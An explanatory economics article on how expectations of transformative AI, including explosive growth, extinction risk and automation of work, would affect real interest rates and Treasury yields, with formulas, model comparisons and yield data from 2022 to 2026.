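The coefficient γ matters again if AI is also likely to speed up growth in the more ordinary future. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that growth in the last fifteen years is 30 percent, and that it is otherwise 4.5 percent, the middle of the range that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. The yield then rises by 0.63 points if γ is 0.2, by 1.25 if it is 0.5, by 2.0 if it is 1 and by 3.2 if it is 2. Most of the difference between these figures comes from the 4.5 percent growth. An investor trying to predict yields would therefore learn more from studying γ at moderate growth rates than at 30 percent,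 where there are no data.

### Other probabilities and shorter bonds

| Probability of fast growth | Ceiling, ten-year bond (points) | Ceiling, thirty-year bond (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |

Ten-year bonds have a higher ceiling than thirty-year bonds because the same loss of value is spread over fewer years. But the probability used for a ten-year bond must be the chance that fast growth makes people very rich within ten years. Someone who puts that chance at 20 percent over thirty years would normally put it much lower over ten. If the chance is the same every year, the ceiling is close to that yearly chance at every maturity.

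The formula can also be used to find the lowest probability of explosive growth that could produce a given rise in yields. Investors would have to see at least a 26 percent chance of explosive growth for it to add one point to a thirty-year yield, and at least a 59 percent chance for it to add three. They can take explosive growth seriously, giving it a 10 or 20 percent chance, and still move the yield less than ordinary changes in monetary policy do.

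If financial markets were highly confident that a new industrial revolution was coming, it would be hard to miss. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said only that they do not seem to be predicting one "with any strong degree of confidence".

### AI that could arrive in any year

Actual forecasts spread the arrival of transformative AI over many years. In their 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues based their probabilities on the work of Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The yearly chance of arrival starts at 2 percent, rises to 3 percent around 2030 and is 4 percent from 2037 to 2052. They assumed that if transformative AI arrives, there is an 85 percent chance that growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year and a 15 percent chance that humanity goes extinct. The extinction estimate came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. With impatience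 of 1 percent and a γ of 1, the thirty-year real rate rises from 2.8 to 5.9 percent.

They then varied the probability that AI arrives. The table compares their results with the ceilings that their yearly probabilities imply. The ceilings are slightly higher than the formula above gives because the post compounds interest once a year.

| Chance that AI arrives | Implied chance within 30 years | Rise in thirty-year rate (points) | Ceiling (points) |
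|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 63% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 | 15.3 |

Every result falls 10 to 20 percent short of its ceiling, mainly because AI might arrive only a few years before the bond matures, leaving people little time to get rich by then.

For the same reason, γ matters more here than in the example with a fixed starting date. With Cotra's probabilities and no risk of extinction, the thirty-year rate rises by about 1.3 percentage points if γ is 0.2, 2.3 if it is 0.5, 2.9 if it is 1 and 3.3 if it is 2. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 adds a full point, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds less than half a point, so γ makes the most difference within the range of historical estimates, 0.2 to 1.

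Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the shortest timelines. Their table supports this, since a rise of 6.5 or 13 points would have been unmistakable. They also suggested that markets did not expect any timeline as short as Cotra's. That is reasonable if γ is 1, but if γ is 0.2, Cotra's timeline would have added only 1.3 points, less than real yields rose during 2022. A 20 percent chance by 2043 would have been hard to detect even if γ were 1.

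The possibility of a bad economic outcome lowers these numbers further. When Chow and colleagues added a 20 percent chance that the economy stagnates for good by 2053, Cotra's timeline raised the rate by 2.1 percentage points instead of 3.1. If the economy stagnates, their model keeps growth at zero, so AI never makes people rich and the bond keeps its value.

### Why abundance and extinction look alike

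Whether AI turns out well or badly hardly changes the thirty-year rate. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that AI causes extinction from zero to 100 percent, the rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. At 100 percent, the bond becomes worthless when AI arrives, so the total rise due to AI, 3.5 points, equals the ceiling.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the two extremes "doom" and "bliss". In their model, nobody's wellbeing depends on their assets after a certain date, either because everyone is dead or because everyone can consume as much as they like. The discount factor is zero after that date in both cases. Bond prices depend on the chance that the date comes before the bond matures, and they contain no information about whether investors have doom or bliss in mind.

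The p in the ceiling formula is therefore the combined probability of abundance and extinction. If investors put 15 percent on abundance and 5 percent on extinction, the ceiling on the rise in a thirty-year yield is 0.74 percentage points, the same as for a 20 percent chance of abundance alone. A rise in yields could reflect hope of abundance, fear of extinction or both.

Fast growth and extinction have the same effect on yields only if growth makes people so rich that extra money hardly matters to them. Extinction makes a bond worthless whatever γ is, but growth does so only if γ times the total extra growth is large. With Cotra's probabilities and a γ of 0.2, AI that always leads to fast growth adds 1.3 percentage points to yields, while AI that always leads to extinction adds 3.5.

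In the 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi propose a way to check whether a change in bond prices comes only from these extremes. They compare an ordinary Treasury bond with an inflation-linked one that matures on the same day. If the only change is that investors think doom or bliss is more likely, both prices fall by the same percentage, so their ratio stays the same. A change in the ratio means investors have also changed their minds about something else, such as inflation in the futures where money still matters. They use this test in their study of yields around AI model releases, but it cannot distinguish doom from bliss.

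Chow and colleagues searched for studies of how extinction risk affects interest rates and found essentially none, so they relied on how individuals respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They are an imperfect guide to extinction, because a person who expects to die may still save for their children, who would not survive an extinction.

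A disaster that leaves survivors has the opposite effect. People left poor by a war or pandemic value a safe payment highly, so the risk of such a disaster raises bond prices and lowers yields.

### When uncertainty makes people save more

The precautionary-saving term, −½γ²Var, comes from a property of the bell curve. If total log growth X over T years follows a bell curve with mean m and variance V, the average of e^(−γX) is e^(−γm + ½γ²V), and the yield is

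y = ρ + γm/T − ½γ²V/T

This formula works well when growth varies by a few percentage points from year to year, but it fails badly for a small chance of an enormous jump. In the example with a 20 percent chance of 30 percent growth, the extra log growth is 4.2 with probability 20 percent and otherwise zero, so its mean is 0.84 and its variance is 2.82. According to the formula, the yield falls by 1.9 points with a γ of 1 and by 13.2 points with a γ of 2. In fact, it rises by 0.73 and 0.74 points, respectively.

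The formula gives the wrong answer because it assumes a bell curve, which is symmetric. A bell curve with this mean and variance puts an 18 percent probability on people having less than half of what they would have had without AI. A bond is worth so much to people that poor that those outcomes dominate the average. In the example, AI can only make people richer, so it gives nobody a reason to save more. Chow and colleagues state the general rule in their November 2023 paper: news that raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none must raise the real rate.

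Adding further terms to account for the asymmetry does not fix the formula. At a γ of 1, the next term adds 4.0 points, more than five times the correct answer, and later terms cancel most of it. Averaging the discount factors directly is simpler and safer.

Precautionary saving can still hold yields down if AI might leave people worse off. Suppose that, besides the 20 percent chance of fast growth, there is a 5 percent chance that AI halves people's consumption by the time the bond matures. A payment in that bad future is worth twice as much as in the ordinary one if γ is 1, and four times as much if γ is 2. Overall, the yield then rises by 0.53 points if γ is 1 but by only 0.17 if γ is 2. If γ is 3, the yield falls by about half a point, even though investors think a boom is four times as likely as a collapse.

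A high γ therefore barely changes the bond's value in a boom, which is already close to zero, but greatly increases its value in a collapse. If γ is well above 1, as several of the household studies suggest, yields should depend mainly on how likely investors think a bad outcome is.

### Discounting the distant future

Economists who study climate policy reached the same mathematics when they asked what a benefit a century or more away is worth today if nobody knows what interest rates will be. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that they should average the discount factors across scenarios, not the interest rates. In one of the paper's scenarios, which resembles the hopes for AI, historians a century from now look back on "prodigious rates of technological progress" from some technology nobody has yet imagined. In another,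 the world is crowded and polluted, and people are disappointed in the pace of change.

Suppose investors will learn tomorrow whether the real rate will be 3 percent forever (80 percent probability) or 31 percent forever (20 percent probability). The probability-weighted average of the two rates is 8.6 percent. Averaging the discount factors instead gives much lower yields, which fall with maturity.

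| Maturity | Yield |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0% |
| 10 years | 5.1% |
| 30 years | 3.7% |
| 100 years | 3.2% |

Compounding soon brings the present value of a payment in the high-rate scenario close to zero, so that scenario adds almost nothing to the average. Weitzman proved that the yield approaches the lowest possible rate as maturity increases. Under the ceiling formula, the yield on a T-year bond can exceed the lower rate by at most −ln(1 − p)/T, which falls from 0.74 percentage points at thirty years to 0.22 at a hundred.

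Christian Gollier objected that the argument seems to work just as well in reverse. An investor could instead average what a dollar invested today would grow to in each scenario. In the example above, that gives a thirty-year rate of 25.6 percent, and the rate rises with maturity towards the highest rate in any scenario. Economists called this contradiction the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

Gollier and Weitzman together resolved the disagreement between the two methods in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). The scenario in which investments do spectacularly well dominates the average of future values, but people in that scenario are rich and gain little from an extra dollar. When both methods weight each scenario by what a dollar is worth to the people in it, they give the same rate, which falls towards the lowest possible rate as maturity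 increases. When γ is 1, Weitzman's original formula is exactly right, because people then consume the same amount today whichever rate they learn of. For other values of γ, the probabilities need adjusting, but the rate still falls with maturity.

This result requires lasting uncertainty. If growth varied randomly around a known average, good and bad years would largely cancel out over three decades, and long yields would have no particular tendency to fall. Uncertainty about AI is lasting because investors do not know what the average growth rate will be.

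### What could break the ceiling

The ceiling holds only if nothing changes except the fast-growth future. Yields could exceed it if, for example, people consumed less today. A bond's value depends on what a unit of consumption is worth in the future compared with now. Cutting back makes consumption worth more now, so a bond loses value in every future, including the ordinary one.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over all human work and the wages go to households in proportion to their wealth at the time. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives. With arrival dates based on Cotra's forecasts, the thirty-year rate is 7.2 percent without this competition and 12.2 percent with it. With forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, it is 5.7 percent without the competition and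 12.5 percent with it. Within each pair of figures, the chance of AI and the growth it brings are the same.

In the race, households start by saving around 80 percent of output. If they cut their consumption to a third, a γ of 1 makes an extra unit of consumption today worth three times as much, and that alone adds 3.7 points to a thirty-year yield. Maresca admits that saving on this scale is extreme, and with a more plausible response the ceiling would be only slightly too low. Heavy investment in AI would have a similar effect if it left less to consume now, and Federal Reserve Governor Barr expects such investment to push rates up, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*

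The formula also assumes that the government is sure to pay. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that faster growth would make US government debt safer, because it pushes taxpayers into higher brackets, so tax revenue grows faster than income. By their estimate, uncertainty about growth of half a percentage point either way adds about $0.7 trillion to the value of Treasury bonds, even if expected growth stays the same. This would hold yields down, unless Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts.

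Finally, people might not share in the growth. The formula limits how far yields can rise, but it doesn't guarantee that they rise at all. In Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), total consumption jumps by 50 percent in a "singularity", but the household that sets asset prices loses half of its share and consumes 25 percent less. With Chen's γ of 4, a bond payment is then worth about three times as much to that household as before. If investors saw a 20 percent chance of this happening over the life of a thirty-year bond, its yield would fall by 1.2 percentage points.

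## Could the link vanish or reverse at very high growth?

Both the Ramsey rule and the ceiling formula assume that rapid growth makes people so rich that another $100 means little to them. That could be wrong if AI keeps producing new things worth paying for, or if people care mainly about how they compare with others. It could also be wrong for the people who buy bonds, if the gains from AI go to someone else.

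The historical coefficients of 0.2 to 1 already include the effects of some of these forces. New products, for example, affected savers throughout the twentieth century. Extrapolating from 2 percent growth to 30 percent would overstate the coefficient only if a force starts with AI or gets stronger as growth speeds up.

### New products

*New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk by the economist Philip Trammell, starts with an imagined society whose only consumer good is horses. However many horses its people had, they would probably be worse off than a middle-class person in a rich country today. Trammell and Jones (2026) give a real example in *When GDP Misleads*. The banker Nathan Rothschild was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836, a century before anyone could buy an antibiotic.

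In Trammell's model, people spread their spending evenly over all the products on sale, and they value another unit of each product less the more of it they have. If total spending and the number of products both double, people consume the same amount of each product as before, so another unit is worth just as much to them. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γ(g − n)

where n is the yearly growth of the product range. Only products that differ enough from the old ones count towards n. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not, because people could already buy two loaves.

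Suppose impatience is 1 percent, γ is 2, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and the real rate is 2 percent. The product range must be growing by 1.5 percent a year. An economist who ignored new products would divide the one-point gap between the real rate and impatience by the two points of growth and conclude that γ is 0.5. The table shows what happens in this example if everyone is certain that consumption will grow by 30 percent a year.

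| Yearly growth of the product range | Real rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|
| 1.5%, as before | 58% |
| 22.5%, still three quarters of consumption growth | 16% |
| 29.5% | 2% |

The economist's coefficient of 0.5 also gives 16 percent, so the extrapolation is correct if new products keep accounting for the same share of growth. If AI mostly makes existing products cheaper, the extrapolation is far too low, a possibility sceptics rarely mention.

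New products may also help explain why household studies find a γ of 2 or more while the regressions on growth forecasts find about 0.5. A homeowner who borrows less to get a better mortgage rate will have the same products available next year however much they borrow, so the choice reveals γ itself. When expected growth changes, the expected arrival of new products probably changes too, and a regression measures only the net effect. According to the abstract of Trammell's 2023 paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), people can value extra consumption much less as they consume more today and still save a lot, because their money will buy new things later.

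For growth to have no effect on interest rates, the growth rate of the product range would have to rise by one percentage point for every extra point of consumption growth. In the example, the range would double every two or three years, compared with every 47 years before. An AI that does research might invent products that quickly, but if the range grew any more slowly, interest rates would still rise. If γ is 2 and investors are certain of 30 percent growth in the second half of a thirty-year bond's life, the bond's yield rises by more than a percentage point unless new products offset about 96 percent of the extra growth.

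For rates to fall, growth in the range of products would have to speed up even more than growth in consumption. A single very desirable and expensive invention might also lower rates. If people expected to be able to buy an extra thirty years of healthy life in 2045, many would start saving now.

Trammell and Jones use the Ramsey rule to infer from interest rates how quickly marginal utility has fallen. They assume impatience of 1 percent and add one point to the yield on US Treasury bills, because investors accept a lower yield on bills for their convenience. The resulting real rate averaged 0.9 percent from 1940 to 2024. Taken literally, this means that an extra unit of consumption was worth as much in 2024 as in 1940, although consumption had grown by about 2 percent a year.

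That would be strong evidence for new products if it did not depend so heavily on the 1940s. The real rate averaged −3.9 percent in that decade, during and just after a war in which the government held interest rates down. From 1980 to 2024 it averaged 1.9 percent, which implies that marginal utility fell by 0.9 percent a year and that the coefficient was a little under 0.5. The method also treats everything else that lowers interest rates, such as precautionary saving, as if it kept marginal utility high.

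Scanlon (2019), in *New goods and asset prices*, distinguishes new groups of products from new brands. New groups give people a reason to save, which lowers the safe rate. Variation in how fast brands and quality improve makes shares riskier, so shareholders demand a higher return. This mechanism doesn't require unusual growth, so it should already affect the historical data.

Improvements to existing products would do less to lower interest rates than a January 2025 Marginal Revolution post suggests. The post quotes Nicholas Decker, who imagines goods that improve greatly while their prices stay the same. Each dollar would then bring more satisfaction in the future, so people would save more and interest rates could fall. But people would also already be better off, so they would value additional consumption less. If everything becomes twice as good, a dollar buys twice as much, but the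 value of each additional unit of consumption falls by a factor of 2^γ. These effects cancel if γ is 1, and if γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before.

Decker's conclusion therefore requires a γ below 1 or products that do something entirely new. Even with a low γ, the conclusion would not apply to inflation-linked bonds if statisticians counted the better quality as a fall in prices, because the bonds' payments would shrink too.

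New products can also lower measured growth. In an example from Trammell and Jones, an economy at first produces only food, and output per worker rises by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, where productivity rises by only 1 percent a year. As people get their fill of food, they spend more and more of their money on concerts, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. The invention makes people better off, but measured GDP eventually becomes lower than it would have been without it.

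The same could happen with AI. In a Substack essay, Trammell argues that self-replicating robots could make prosperity explode without GDP exploding, or the reverse. A forecast of 30 percent measured growth would be compatible with unchanged interest rates only if AI kept inventing products that people value and also produced them in rapidly growing quantities.

### Keeping up with the neighbours

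People may also want money to be better off than others. Chow and colleagues discuss an extreme case of external habit, in which people care only about the difference between their own consumption and the average. If everyone becomes fifty times as rich, the differences stay the same and an extra unit of consumption is worth as much as before, so growth has no effect on interest rates in this case.

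This result depends on people comparing absolute amounts. If they compare percentages, growth still lowers the value of an extra unit. Once everyone is fifty times as rich, someone who wants to consume 1 percent more than the neighbours needs fifty times as much money, so each unit buys a fiftieth as much standing. The coefficient is then exactly 1, even if people care only about their rank. Competition for things in fixed supply, such as houses by the sea, works much the same way, because their prices rise with everyone's income.

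A weaker version of the comparison in absolute amounts doesn't reduce the coefficient. Suppose people care about how far their consumption exceeds 80 percent of the average. When everyone's consumption doubles, that excess doubles too, so marginal utility falls just as it would if nobody compared. Chow and colleagues report that growth still raises the real rate if people instead compare their consumption with their own past level.

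External habit threatens the extrapolation more if social standing is one of several things people get from money. Suppose a tenth of the value of an extra unit today comes from being ahead of others in absolute terms, and that part never falls. The rest falls as people get richer, with a γ of 1. The coefficient is then 0.9 today, about 0.5 when people are ten times as rich, and 0.15 when they are fifty times as rich. This decline could not appear in data on growth of 1 to 3 percent, because people in those data never got rich enough.

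A permanent floor under the value of money also limits how far yields can rise. The next table gives the most a thirty-year yield can rise, regardless of the growth rate or the γ that applies to the rest of the value.

| Part of an extra unit's value that never falls | Highest rise if fast growth is certain (points) | Highest rise if fast growth has a 20% chance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0.74 |
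| 10% | 7.7 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.07 |

A floor of 10 percent would still allow yields to rise a great deal if investors were certain of fast growth. If they gave fast growth a one in five chance, the floor would hardly matter, because yields could not rise by a full point even without it. Only someone who thinks at least half the value of money would survive unlimited growth has a strong reason to expect yields to stay where they are.

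### Savers who expect to lose their wages

Unlike in the cases so far, not everyone shares in the growth in Caleb Maresca's 2026 model. AI automates most human work, and the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduces, the equity premium (the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets) rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Merely expecting such an AI slightly lowers yields on bonds of every maturity, even if firms adopt it quickly.

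The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's explanation. Some people live on their wages and can buy only safe assets, not shares or other risky capital. When they expect AI to take their work, they save as much as they can to protect their future purchasing power. In doing so, they bid up the price of bonds and push the yield down.

The Ramsey rule can still hold for these workers, but with their own consumption growth in place of the economy's. With impatience of 1 percent and a γ of 1, a worker who expects consumption to fall by 1 percent a year would accept a real rate of zero. In the models with unequal households that Chow and colleagues review, the rate depends on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. They conclude that growth still raises rates in those models, but this requires the marginal saver's income to rise when total income does,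 and in Maresca's model that income falls.

Growth this fast can fail to benefit workers only if their share of output collapses. Suppose they receive 60 percent of output today. After fifteen years of 11 percent growth, output is about 3.6 times what it would have been at 2 percent, so workers' share would have to drop to 17 percent to leave them no better off than without AI. At 30 percent growth over the same period, it would have to drop below 2 percent, and lower still for wages to fall below today's level. Nearly complete automation could reduce their share that much, but if people kept even a tenth of output as wages, workers would get very rich at 30 percent growth.

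Workers who could buy AI shares to protect themselves would have less need for bonds. In *Hedging the Singularity*, investors who fear that AI will displace their consumption buy AI shares as insurance, which drives up their price. Workers' lack of access to shares is realistic for many people, since the wealthiest 10 percent of US households own almost 90 percent of the shares and mutual funds that households hold, according to the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026).

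The same inequality makes it harder for workers to affect bond prices. People without shares usually have little other wealth, and they would have to save enough to outbid the pension funds, foreign governments and rich investors who now hold most government bonds. Owners of capital who expect to become much richer would also want to borrow at a real rate of zero, to spend more now or to buy more capital, and governments would be tempted to borrow too. The rate can stay that low only if the owners cannot borrow more or consider it too risky.

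There is no sign yet that workers are saving in this way. Horwich reports that the US personal saving rate has mostly fallen since AI became widely known and is close to its historical low. Minneapolis Fed economists Cristina Arellano and Alisdair McKay doubt that households are preparing for either a richer or a poorer future because of AI. If they are right, households are not spending in advance of a boom either. Chow and colleagues point out that bond prices can still reflect a coming boom if financial investors foresee it.

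Maresca's mechanism would make it wrong to extrapolate the historical link to very high growth. Wages in most rich countries have risen roughly in line with output over the long run, so historical data include little of the fear that drives the model. But that fear comes from automation, not from the growth rate. Widespread automation could lower yields even if it raised growth only to 5 percent, while 30 percent growth would raise yields if workers shared in it.

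### Saving by the owners of capital

If income moves from workers to the owners of capital, the owners' saving also matters. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, starts from the observation that rich people save a larger share of their income. AI investment adds to productive capacity and shifts income towards capital owners, whose extra saving can then sustain a permanently larger capital stock. To reach that larger stock, the economy needs a period of optimism that pushes share prices above what rational investors would pay.

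During that period, the real interest rate rises. The optimism increases demand for investment, and capital owners put off consumption to pay for it. If share prices fall before the capital stock passes a certain threshold, the economy returns to its old state. If they fall later, the capital remains, and the economy ends up with higher wages and a *lower* real interest rate than before.

In Caballero's model, while capital owners are postponing consumption during the build-up, their consumption is set to grow quickly and the real rate is high, as the Ramsey rule predicts. The low rate comes after the build-up, so the model is not an example of fast growth with low rates.

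Someone who uses the model but looks only at thirty-year bonds could still be misled. Suppose the real rate would normally be 2.5 percent, and the boom raises it to 6 percent for five years before it settles at 1.5 percent. Investors who foresaw this would price a ten-year bond to yield about 3.8 percent, more than a point above normal, and a thirty-year bond to yield about 2.3 percent, slightly below normal. A researcher could detect such a boom only by comparing bonds of different maturities.

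Rich people save more at any growth rate, so past shifts of income towards them have probably already lowered real rates somewhat. Caballero's feedback could weaken the link further if AI shifted income much faster than before, but it raises rates during the boom itself.

### A race to own AI

Interest rates rise instead in Maresca's 2025 model, where households compete to build up wealth before AI takes over their work. Every household can own capital. In the main version, a household with 10 percent more capital than average when AI arrives gets 10 percent more of the AI's work. Maresca also tried stronger versions, in which the same household gets about 21 or 46 percent more. The table shows one-year real rates in the first year that people expect AI.

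| Extra AI work for a household with 10% more capital | One-year rate, Cotra's dates | One-year rate, Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| 21% | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| 46% | 10.9% | 18.5% |

AI raises growth to 30 percent a year in every row, including the top one, where households do not compete to own capital. If no one expected AI, the one-year rate in the model would be 2.8 percent. The prospect of growth therefore adds only about a quarter of a point to that rate, because AI is unlikely to arrive within a year. Almost all of the rise in the other rows comes from the competition to own capital.

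Bonds have to pay so much because capital earns its usual return and also gives a household a claim on the AI's future work, while bonds give no such claim. If bonds paid only the usual return, every household would try to borrow without limit to buy capital, so the interest rate has to rise until that is no longer profitable. The extra saving adds to the capital stock, which lowers the ordinary return on capital while the interest rate stays high. Since all households are identical, none gets ahead, and they all consume less than they would if they could agree not to compete for these claims.

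The rise in yields depends on Maresca's assumption that capital and bonds differ in this way. If a household's share of AI work depended on its total wealth, including bonds, people would also want bonds to increase their share. Investors would then demand no extra return on bonds, and bond yields would follow the falling return on capital. Competition to build up wealth before AI arrives could therefore raise or lower yields, depending on which kinds of wealth people think will count toward their share. Maresca's assumption is reasonable because company shares and land seem more likely than government bonds to give a claim on the new economy.

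A race of this kind doesn't happen in ordinary growth, when people can expect to go on working. Like the 2026 model, it would make the historical coefficient a poor guide, but here yields would rise by more than the coefficient predicts. High yields would also be harder to interpret, since they could reflect fear of being left out more than expectations of growth. Maresca told readers of the second paper that the two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", The Breakdown reports. The main difference between the models is whether people who fear for their wages can buy capital or only safe assets.

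### High returns on capital, low yields on bonds

Firms' investment in AI should also push rates up. Horwich reports that the five largest investors in AI data centres spent $200 billion on capital equipment in 2024 and that forecasters expect nearly $1 trillion by 2027. Total US private investment is about $5.5 trillion. So far, weaker housing investment has offset most of the increase, and private investment has been a roughly constant share of GDP since 2018. Housing investment can't fall below zero, so it couldn't offset the investment boom that would come with 30 percent growth for long.

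Arellano gives another reason why the effect has been small. The technology sector accounts for about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of consumption. The natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, depends more on consumption growth than on output growth, so a boom confined to technology may not raise it much. This would limit the effect mainly in the early years of a boom, before the extra output reaches consumers.

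Some policymakers expect AI to lower interest rates for a different reason. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, and the economist Stephen Miran expect AI to reduce production costs and inflation. Lower inflation would reduce the yield on ordinary bonds but would not by itself reduce the yield on inflation-linked bonds, so the argument has little bearing on real rates.

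Strong demand for capital raises the return on shares and factories, but safe bonds can pay less because investors want a premium for taking risk. If capital has an expected return of 30 percent and the safe yield is 3 percent, the premium is 27 points. Investors must consider that fair payment for the risk of owning capital. Otherwise they would sell bonds to buy capital, and the bond yield would rise.

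A 27-point premium requires a lot of risk. If growth follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and investors' consumption moves one for one with the value of their capital, the premium is γVar, the growth coefficient times the variance of consumption growth. With a γ of 3, investors' yearly consumption growth would need a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, about fifteen times that of a calm economy. Even with a γ of 10, it would need to be 16 points. These figures are less implausible for a founder whose whole fortune is in one AI company than for a retiree or a pension fund.

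More moderate risk can still keep yields low when growth is more moderate. In Wachter and Wachter's model, with long-run growth of about 7 percent a year and a growth coefficient of 1, the real rate rises by only about half a point because growth is so uncertain that people save as a precaution. Without risk, it would rise by around 5 points, as the Ramsey rule predicts. The equity premium rises by about 3 points.

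A premium that was the same at every growth rate would lower yields without weakening their link to growth. The link would disappear only if the premium rose almost point for point with the return on capital. Past changes in growth of a point or two probably involved little extra risk of this kind, so historical estimates would not reflect a rising premium. An AI boom could bring much more risk, since nobody knows which companies would survive it or how governments would tax the winners.

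Investors who grow more confident of fast growth would have less reason to pay for safety, unless they are still unsure who will receive the gains. A high risk premium can therefore explain low yields much more easily if investors think 30 percent growth is only possible than if they are certain of it and expect to share in the gains.

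## Do yields since 2022 look like a response to enormous expected growth?

The US ten-year real yield has risen by more than three and a half percentage points since January 2022, and some AI forecasts imply a rise of about that size. But most of the increase came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers who study the days and weeks around AI model releases have found that yields fell more often than they rose.

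### A climb that began before ChatGPT

The table gives monthly averages from two official series, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, in FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The ten-year figure for May 2026 comes from its archive, ALFRED. The last column is a rough estimate of the real rate that investors could lock in for years eleven to thirty, based on treating each yield as an average over the life of the bond.

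| Month | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield | Implied rate, years 11 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | −0.69% | −0.14% | 0.1% |
| November 2022 | 1.52% | 1.60% | 1.6% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% | 2.5% |
| September 2024 | 1.62% | 1.93% | 2.1% |
| December 2024 | 2.09% | 2.31% | 2.4% |
| May 2026 | 2.04% | 2.73% | 3.1% |

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. By then the ten-year yield had risen by 2.2 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by 1.7. The Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and had raised its rate from near zero to almost 4 percent.

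The period from December 2024 to May 2026 looks more like a response to AI. The ten-year yield hardly changed, but the thirty-year yield rose by 0.4 percentage points, so the implied rate for the years beyond the first ten rose by about 0.65 points. Investors could have caused this by expecting a boom only in the late 2030s or later, but also by worrying about government debt or wanting more compensation for tying up their money for thirty years. Yields alone don't show which of these was the cause.

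The ten-year yield has climbed quickly since May 2026. In August it averaged 2.40 percent, matching its October 2023 peak, which had been the highest since 2008. It averaged 2.64 percent in September and 2.78 percent in October, according to FRED. On 3 December it was 2.95 percent (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). That is above the highest monthly average in the FRED series, which begins in 2003, but well below the 3.5 to 4 percent of the late 1990s. The thirty-year yield has probably risen since May too, since the two moved almost point for point in the autumn of 2023.

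Most of the rise in ten-year yields from late February to September 2026 was in real yields rather than compensation for expected inflation, according to a comparison of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds in *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026). Actual inflation may still have contributed by making investors expect tighter monetary policy. Consumer prices rose by 4.1 percent in the year to October.

In November 2026, real yields rose while investors became less confident about AI. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), AI shares sold off and investors worried that spending on computing power would slow. Oil prices fell, and the American and British central banks seemed more willing to tighten. The average inflation rate implied by US ten-year bond prices dropped from 2.36 to 2.15 percent. Inflation-linked bonds worldwide lost 1.91 percent, while ordinary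 government bonds lost 0.43 percent. One month proves little, but real yields should have fallen if optimism about AI growth had been the main force behind them.

### Thirty model releases

Economists look at how yields move around AI news to separate the effect of AI from everything else that moves yields. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured yields from six weeks before each release to six weeks after, and also from three weeks before to three weeks after. The windows start before the release because outside testers often had access to a model before the public did.

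Yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell. At some maturities, the average decline was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points). Most of the decline began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, and yields were still lower six weeks afterwards.

Andrews and Farboodi then drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce such a decline. For the shorter window, chance produced one about 4 percent of the time, after a correction for the number of maturities tested. For the longer window, the figure was 13 percent, so the pattern is suggestive but not firmly established.

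The results are stronger when the releases are split by how forecasts of general AI changed around them. Metaculus users predict when the first general AI system will appear, and their median predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, where it was statistically significant in both windows. Over the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the predicted date moved earlier by more.

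Oddly, though, yields did not rise when the date moved back. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news. On a separate Metaculus question, the predicted chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "bad" releases and by 1.3 points around the 17 "good" ones.

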